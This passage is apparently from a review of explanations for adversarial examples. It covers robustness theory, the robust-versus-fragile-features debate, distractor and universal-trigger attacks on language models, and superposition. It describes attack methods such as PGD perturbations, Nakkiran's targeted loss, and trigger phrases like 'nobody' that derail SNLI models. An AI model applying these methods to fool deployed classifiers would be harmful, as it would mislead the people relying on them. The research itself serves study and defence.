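### Robustness that is possible but needs more data

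Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) were less pessimistic. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, they argued that a robust classifier may exist, but that learning it can take many more examples than learning one that is merely accurate.

Their main model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a centre yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so the noise in any one coordinate can be several times larger than the signal.

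One labelled example (x, y) is nevertheless enough for ordinary accuracy. With high probability, a linear classifier with weights w = yx classifies at least 99% of new inputs correctly. Its weights are mostly noise, but when the classifier sums d terms, the noise largely cancels and the signal adds up to about d.

Under attack, the noise no longer cancels. With one training example, the weights are about σ in size, so the largest shift under an ℓ∞ limit of ε (again ε times the sum of the absolute weights) is about εσd. This is greater than the signal once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. To keep the attacker's shift below the signal, n has to be at least about ε²σ², and with σ near d^(1/4) this is

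$$n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant multiple of this many examples is enough for ε up to 1/4, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the classifier's expected error under attack is almost 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of coordinates roughly doubles the number of examples needed for accuracy under attack, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

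How many more examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and learns from a single example. MNIST digits are mostly black or white, which may be why robust training works so much better on them than on CIFAR-10. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified almost all attacked training pictures but only 47% of attacked test pictures. The success of later models trained on millions of synthetic images fits the idea that robustness takes more data, although those models also differ from the 2018 network in other ways. Photographs do not fit the theorem's assumption that the data form two round clouds, so the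 theorem cannot be used to calculate how many photographs would be enough.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Gilmer and colleagues already had evidence for this from MNIST. They split the space of digits with a flat boundary that left 1% of the digits on one side, and the mean distance from a digit to that side was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow a much more robust classifier.

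That cut ran across a direction in which digits vary widely. A cut across a direction of little variation isolated 0.01% of the digits, yet its mean distance was 0.084. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's view that a boundary lies close to the data when it tilts towards directions of low variance.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a general test. Their algorithm searches for a region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within ε. If such a region exists, a classifier could make all its errors there and still be robust on the rest. The limits on robustness they estimated for standard image collections were mostly far above the robustness that trained models achieved.

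Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used flat cuts to find better regions. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%, compared with the 73.71% reached by the leading RobustBench model. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial inputs, though they did not show that any algorithm can learn a classifier whose errors fall in such regions. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit must account for labels as well as images.

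The generator theorem leaves an even larger gap between theory and measurement. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a perturbation with 10% of the image's norm is enough to change any classifier's answer on a quarter of images. The perturbation actually needed was only 0.02% for an ordinarily trained network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The data was the same for both networks, so the tenfold difference must come from training.

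One objection to all the impossibility theorems is that real classes may be well separated. If each class occupies a small region far from the others, a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a proof by Pal and colleagues of a precise version of this claim. The proof also shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its images fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows.

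To test for localisation, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class in three collections: vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. Each box had volume e^(−λd), with λ at least 0.66 for every class and rising with resolution. The cube theorem then gives a useful guarantee only if π times the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds λ. Successful attacks typically needed a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less, and π times that is about 0.0003. The boxes are rough estimates, because the group had to create dozens of variants of each picture to have enough data, but 0.0003 is about 2,000 times too small to meet the theorem's condition.

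Localisation doesn't guarantee separation, which the group considers generally intractable to check for real images, so they also measured robustness directly. They trained 192 networks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change needed for a 90% attack success rate fell as resolution increased, by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for AI-generated ones.

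Shafahi and colleagues had found a different pattern when they enlarged MNIST digits by duplicating pixels. Ordinarily trained classifiers became easier to fool, but adversarially trained ones withstood perturbations that grew in proportion to the image, as Shafahi and colleagues' theory predicts for the best possible classifier. Duplicated pixels add no information, whereas a sharper photograph contains new detail that a network can learn to depend on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether their result comes from the geometry of the images or the architecture of the networks.

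## The view that networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns

The extra detail in a sharper photograph can help a network recognise what the picture shows, but it can also be easy for an attacker to change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) bases a general explanation of adversarial examples on this idea. Ordinary training optimises a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. If a faint texture predicts "dog" as well as ears or a tail do, training does not favour the ears or tail. An attacker can then change the network's answer by altering the texture, while a person still sees the same dog.

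### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, which means that for some ρ > 0

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \geq \rho$$

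It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change, so that for some γ > 0

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in S} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already invented a task with both robust and fragile features. The first input number, x₁, equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.06, the attacker can reduce the correlation of x₁ with the label only from 0.90 to 0.84, but can reverse the correlation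 of each other number from 0.03 to −0.03.

The average of the weak features nevertheless has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Under attack, the mean becomes −0.03y and the sign is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

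Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this choice. If x₁ is right with probability p and the attacker may change each number by at least 2η, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class. An attacked input with a correct x₁ then looks like an ordinary input from the other class with a wrong x₁. Ordinary inputs with a wrong x₁ make up 5% of the data. A classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs can err on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features rather than x₁ on at least four fifths of them. Under attack, it therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of the inputs with a correct x₁. Those inputs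 make up 95% of the data, so the ones it still gets right amount to at most 19% of all inputs.

More data can't help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and finding it only takes more examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) argues that most of those extra examples don't need labels. When Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of real training sets, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images if there were few examples, especially on MNIST. With more examples, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. We would expect this if part of the loss of accuracy doesn't come from a shortage of data, though no experiment with a finite dataset can show that the loss would persist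 no matter how much data was added.

It is less clear that photographs resemble the invented task. People seem to recognise most objects accurately and robustly, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that present networks might still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that accuracy when adversarial training removes those features. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives a reason to be cautious about generalising from simple tasks. On a simple Gaussian task, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data, but nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

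### Training on images stripped of fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features in real photographs by trying to remove them. They couldn't edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to determine which ones to keep.

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, record g(x), the values in the layer just before the logits. These are the features the robust network uses.
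3. Take a different training image at random and adjust its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its values in that layer are close to g(x).
4. Label the result with the class of x. Any feature that the robust network ignores should still come from the random image, and so should not predict this label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

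As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in the first step.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
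| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row never saw an attacked image during training, yet it withstood many attacks that defeat an ordinary network. The training images must therefore affect how vulnerable a network is. They don't seem to be the only influence, because this network is far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

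In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found even less robustness when they repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, one network trained on such images had a robust accuracy of 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. They concluded that changing the data is not enough unless the training method changes too.

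### The relabelling experiment

The second experiment reverses the first, leaving only fragile features to connect the images with their correct classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then used 100 steps of PGD to perturb each training image towards a target class, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class, trained a new network on these images, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

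The target was random in one version, while in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse". To a person, every label in the second version is wrong. A network that learned from the visible shapes would also call dogs frogs in the test and get almost everything wrong.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
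|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The networks did far better, although they learned the true classes only from perturbations that people can hardly see. If the perturbations had exploited only accidental flaws in the first network, training on them should not have helped the second network classify new photographs.

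This also suggests why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed towards the next class. Attacks made for the original network succeeded most often on the architectures that learned most from these images. A survey, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), cites evidence that projecting test images onto the main directions of adversarial perturbations barely changes a network's accuracy. These directions thus seem to carry much of the information that the network uses.

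### Leakage, copying and the meaning of "feature"

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a network may still learn from some robust features in the random version of the experiment. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves the feature slightly towards the value for each new label. This creates a weak correlation that a network could learn from. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy.

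Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the next-class version to deal with this problem. In that version, the robust features point strongly to the wrong label, and a small change can't reverse them. Leakage therefore weakens the 63.3% and 87.9% results more than the lower ones.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network merely copies the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It may well be copying features, but those features wouldn't help it classify new photographs unless they were predictive. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, accept that the attacks contain useful information but attribute it to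 interference between useful circuits inside the network.

The formal definition is easier to criticize than the experiment. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that every data set has non-robust features under this definition, because any robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary inputs. For example, one could take a measure of ear shape and add a term that is zero on every real photograph but changes sharply when someone perturbs the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits similar combinations of a useful part and a fragile, useless one. But an attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would not do well on real photographs.

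### Nakkiran's adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that do behave like accidental flaws. His attack perturbs an image x with true class y towards a target class t, but it also uses ten other networks trained from different random starting points. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

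The first term pushes the attacked network f towards predicting the target class. The second keeps the other networks predicting the true class, which discourages changes that networks trained on the same task would generally respond to.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attack fooled its intended network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled the intended network 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with his own perturbations, the new network gave the true class for 2.5% of test images and the next class for 75.9%, as it had learned to do from the visible shapes in its training images.

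Ordinary PGD did better in the same test, but by less than the original experiment might suggest. The new network gave the true class for 23.7% of images and the next class for 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible shapes than from the perturbations. With ℓ2 perturbations, the figures were 33.2% for the true class and 27.3% for the next. How much a network relies on fragile features evidently depends on the method used to make the perturbations.

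Nakkiran then showed that a network can become fragile even when the task has no obvious fragile features. He generated images that were all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. He trained a deep network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's result for linear classifiers. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) also reports that adversarial error rises with the share of wrong labels when a classifier fits its training data perfectly.

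Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They meant that fixing flaws such as overfitting wouldn't remove the ones that do. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful, which supports the link between transfer and shared features. Both kinds of adversarial example clearly exist, but these experiments don't show how much of an ordinary network's weakness comes from each.

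### Whether the features are useful outside classification

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They used images like those in the last row of the first table, built to keep only what an ordinary classifier uses. They trained an ordinary classifier and three kinds of label-free network on these images. One of the three learned to match altered copies of the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

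On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained as classifiers, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that serve one way of learning and are not "real" features of the images.

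This conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "useful" than Ilyas and colleagues intended. A faint pattern can predict a label well without helping to fill in a missing patch, so failing at that task does not make it an accident of one classifier. But the result does weaken the broader claim that such patterns are as much a part of the image as shapes are, and it means the explanation of transfer applies only to networks that learn in similar ways.

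Robust and non-robust features may also be less separate than the experiments suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) trained a classifier on images in which only non-robust features were useful, and the classifier scored well above chance on images in which only robust ones were. Some non-robust features may therefore be small fragments of patterns that people can recognise, while others are artifacts of a particular image dataset.

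### Distractor sentences in reading tests

Language models can also depend on patterns that usually predict the answer, though these are often easier for people to understand. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs where each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answered John Elway. When Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

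They made these distractors by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For each question, the attack used whichever approved sentence lowered the model's score most. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Ten-word strings that ignored grammar lowered the average for four of the models to 6.7. With one randomly chosen distractor per question, people's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

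The models seem to have relied on matching words between the question and the paragraph. One of them resisted distractors more often when the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question exactly. Word matching usually finds the answer, but a distractor can exploit it, so it fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature if the attacker may add a sentence. The error differs from the one in image attacks, where the classifier is too sensitive to meaningless changes. These models were not sensitive enough to changes in meaning, and treated a sentence about another event as if it answered the question.

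Training on distractors helped one model mainly against the kind it had seen. Its score on the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph. The model had apparently learned to rely on another predictive but fragile pattern by ignoring the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

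### Universal triggers and word cues

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short word sequences that would mislead a model when added to any input. One sequence, "zoning tapping fiennes", has no obvious connection to bad reviews, but putting it in front of favourable film reviews cut one model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

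Triggers for SNLI were much easier to explain. Each SNLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the hypothesis reduced the accuracy of three models on implied hypotheses from about 90% to 0.5% or less, including one model that Wallace and colleagues had not used to find the word.

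They traced the effect to the training data with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

"Nobody" had the highest score of any word for contradiction, and all ten contradiction triggers they listed were in the top 3%. They then chose words from the data alone, without searching for an attack on the model. Adding "tv", one of the words most typical of contradictions, cut one model's accuracy on implied sentences to 1.45%. The word "tv" doesn't negate anything, whereas "nobody" may change what a sentence means. For SNLI, this is direct evidence that a predictive pattern in the data causes the weakness.

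Word cues explain less in other cases. A trigger built around the words "new york" made a SQuAD model give that answer to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where". The words "new york" alone worked for 16.9% of these questions, and surrounding them with words that typically appear near such answers raised the rate only to 19.9%. The trigger always worked when Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to "where", so the model was also relying heavily on the type of answer that the question word called for.

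These figures describe systems from 2017 and 2019, which were far less capable than current language models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) later produced triggers that look natural to people, so filtering out gibberish is not a sufficient defence. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for natural wording in attacks on sentiment classifiers, and retrains the classifiers on the triggers it finds. Retraining on distractors had limited benefit, which suggests that a fair test of retraining needs triggers from a different method than the one that produced the training triggers.

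## The view that networks compress too many features into too few dimensions

Fragile patterns in the data may explain what an attacker changes, but not how the change affects the network internally. One proposed explanation is superposition, which means representing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. A network may benefit from this because each layer holds a fixed number of values. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of only 512 values. But features in superposition interfere with each other, and an attacker can exploit the interference.

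### Five arrows on a sheet of paper

If a layer holds only two values, each of its states can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and each feature as an arrow of length 1 from the centre. The more strongly a feature is present, the farther the point moves along its arrow. Two features fit without conflict if one arrow points right and the other points up, because moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. A third arrow can't be at right angles to both.

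Five arrows can still spread out evenly, like lines from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, and all other pairs are 144° apart. If feature i has the arrow vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the state of the layer is the sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

To read feature j, the next layer measures how far h lies along vⱼ. Since vⱼ·vⱼ = 1, the result is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

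The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is the interference, which is the sum of the other features' strengths, each weighted by the overlap between that feature's arrow and vⱼ. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular. In the pentagon, it is 0.31 for neighbouring arrows and −0.81 for the other pairs.

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.31 when it should be 0. The next layer can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU, which turns negative results into zero. But if both neighbours of feature 1 are present, the reading is 0.62, and subtracting 0.31 still leaves an error of 0.31. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. However, an attacker can deliberately produce the rare combinations.

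### Superposition in a toy network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Their network compresses a list of features x into fewer values and then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Each column of W is the arrow for one feature. With five features and two hidden values, the arrangement of the arrows depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When the features were usually present, the network gave perpendicular arrows to the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU gains nothing from superposition, because it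 can't filter out the interference.

Each row of WᵀW lists how strongly the input features affect one reconstructed feature. Without superposition, the first row is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). In the pentagon it is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of r can shift reconstructed feature 1 the most by changing each input feature in proportion to its entry in the row. The shift, before the ReLU, is r times the row's length, which is 1 without superposition and 1.58 in the pentagon. The additional shift comes entirely from features unrelated to feature 1. For arrows spread as evenly as these, the row's length is the square root of the number of features per dimension, here √2.5.

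Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations up to 10% of the length of the average input vector. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, because superposition is the best strategy for sparse features even with unlimited data. But Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

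### Intervening in both directions

Gorton and Lewis tested for a causal link between superposition and robustness by changing each in turn and measuring the other. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 equally important features into 20 hidden units, using data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability to a one-step gradient attack rose with it. However, vulnerability dipped sharply when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other.

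Sparsity also changes the inputs, so this comparison doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, because fewer ReLUs are active. Their second intervention avoids this problem by comparing networks trained at the same sparsity. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and roughly halved the average interference. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are more robust than others with the same number.

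In a follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examines which features adversarial training removes. In a toy network of the same size, 30 features were strong and 70 were weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while an ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi identifies the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. However, the design of the test made it likely that the weak features would be dropped. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the average length of the whole input, so the perturbation could be several times larger than any weak feature.

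### Measuring superposition in real networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can only estimate its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rebuild a layer's values from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. They reasoned that more superposition should make a layer harder to rebuild. They compared versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths, and found that autoencoders rebuilt the layers of the more robust versions more accurately. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, while the single-step FGSM attack raised it only to 128.

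Reduced superposition was the only explanation Gorton and Lewis could think of for the more accurate reconstruction. But adversarial training might also make a layer's values vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

A different measure gives a less consistent result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also train a sparse autoencoder, then calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. They define the number of effective features as

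$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

and divide it by the number of neurons. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. In toy networks, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

On simple tasks, when the network had ample capacity, adversarial training increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. On harder tasks, or with less capacity, it reduced the number. This pattern appeared in several architectures, including ResNet-18, and on three image collections. Bereska and colleagues concluded that it contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It does contradict the simplest version, in which more features per neuron always mean less robustness. But F measures how many features a network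 uses, not how their arrows overlap. A network could represent more features and still arrange them in a way that makes it harder to fool, as Gorton and Lewis's toy results suggest.

### Predicting the attack from the arrangement

If the arrangement matters, we should be able to use it to calculate which perturbation will work. Stevinson and colleagues tried this on their invented task. The input has one block of numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m hidden values, h = Wₑx, and computes a logit w_c·h for each class c. When m is smaller than k, the class vectors w_c cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

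To change the answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise the logit of t relative to that of s. A perturbation δ changes the difference between them by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\,\delta = \delta \cdot W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

For a given ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ points in the direction of Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, the inputs for class c moved the hidden values roughly along w_c. The best attack therefore changes the inputs for each class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s).

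Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions. The arrow for class 1 points right, the one for class 2 points up, and the one for class 3 points diagonally down and to the right. An attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The inputs for class 3 change most, although class 3 is neither the correct answer nor the target. If the arrow for class 3 points diagonally up and to the right instead, the attack leaves the inputs for class 3 unchanged. Both networks compress three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression doesn't determine the attack.

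The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions, it was about 0. This agreement is limited evidence for superposition, because the gradient in a linear network is a combination of the directions in the formula. PGD would therefore follow them closely even if the class arrows didn't overlap.

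Removing the compression is a better test. With as many hidden values as classes, the network learned perpendicular arrows, and 1,000 attempts at several perturbation sizes produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. The number of classes doesn't explain the difference, since robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class arrow to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs. Superposition is clearly enough to create adversarial examples in this setting.

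### Why attacks would transfer

The best attack depends only on the overlaps between the vectors that represent features. Rotating all the vectors together changes the network's weights but not these overlaps, so two networks whose vectors have the same arrangement have the same best attack, even if their weights look unrelated.

Stevinson and colleagues proposed that correlations in the data lead networks to the same arrangement, because features that often occur together need arrows that interfere little. They tested this with three kinds of training data: one where all features occurred independently, one where classes came in pairs whose features occurred together, and one where classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together. For each kind, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

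| Training data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity is the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps, here for six classes in two dimensions.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. But the first row of the table suggests that similar data isn't enough. Those networks had all learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet attacks rarely transferred between them, because each had arranged the classes differently.

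### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores (logits) of a 12-layer vision transformer. For every successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's logit, and compared this with the change predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original and target classes, which would match by design. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The table shows their results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

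| Bottleneck width | Average overlap | Correlation with predicted push | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On three other image collections, the correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened, although less steeply for those with 100 or 200 classes. A similar effect appeared without any bottleneck. The transformer's last layer has 384 values, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can confine nearly all their variation to a few directions. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the number of directions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

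These correlations show that overlaps influence the form of an attack, though few other results were possible with the narrowest bottleneck. It has only two hidden values, so an attack that moves them from one class towards another has few ways to affect the other eight classes.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. In the toy network, removing the compression eliminated adversarial examples. In the transformer, the average overlap fell by a factor of five, but robust accuracy rose by barely two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, and conclude that vulnerability to attacks isn't just a result of limited capacity. But reducing overlap in the last layer also hardly protected the network. Superposition in earlier layers may be responsible,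 or the main cause may be something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. It can't be necessary in general, because linear classifiers with no hidden layer have them too.

This explanation of transfer may also have limits. Stevinson and colleagues started some runs from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of the classes varied randomly from run to run. If attacks transfer between networks like these, the arrangement of classes in the last layer can't explain why.

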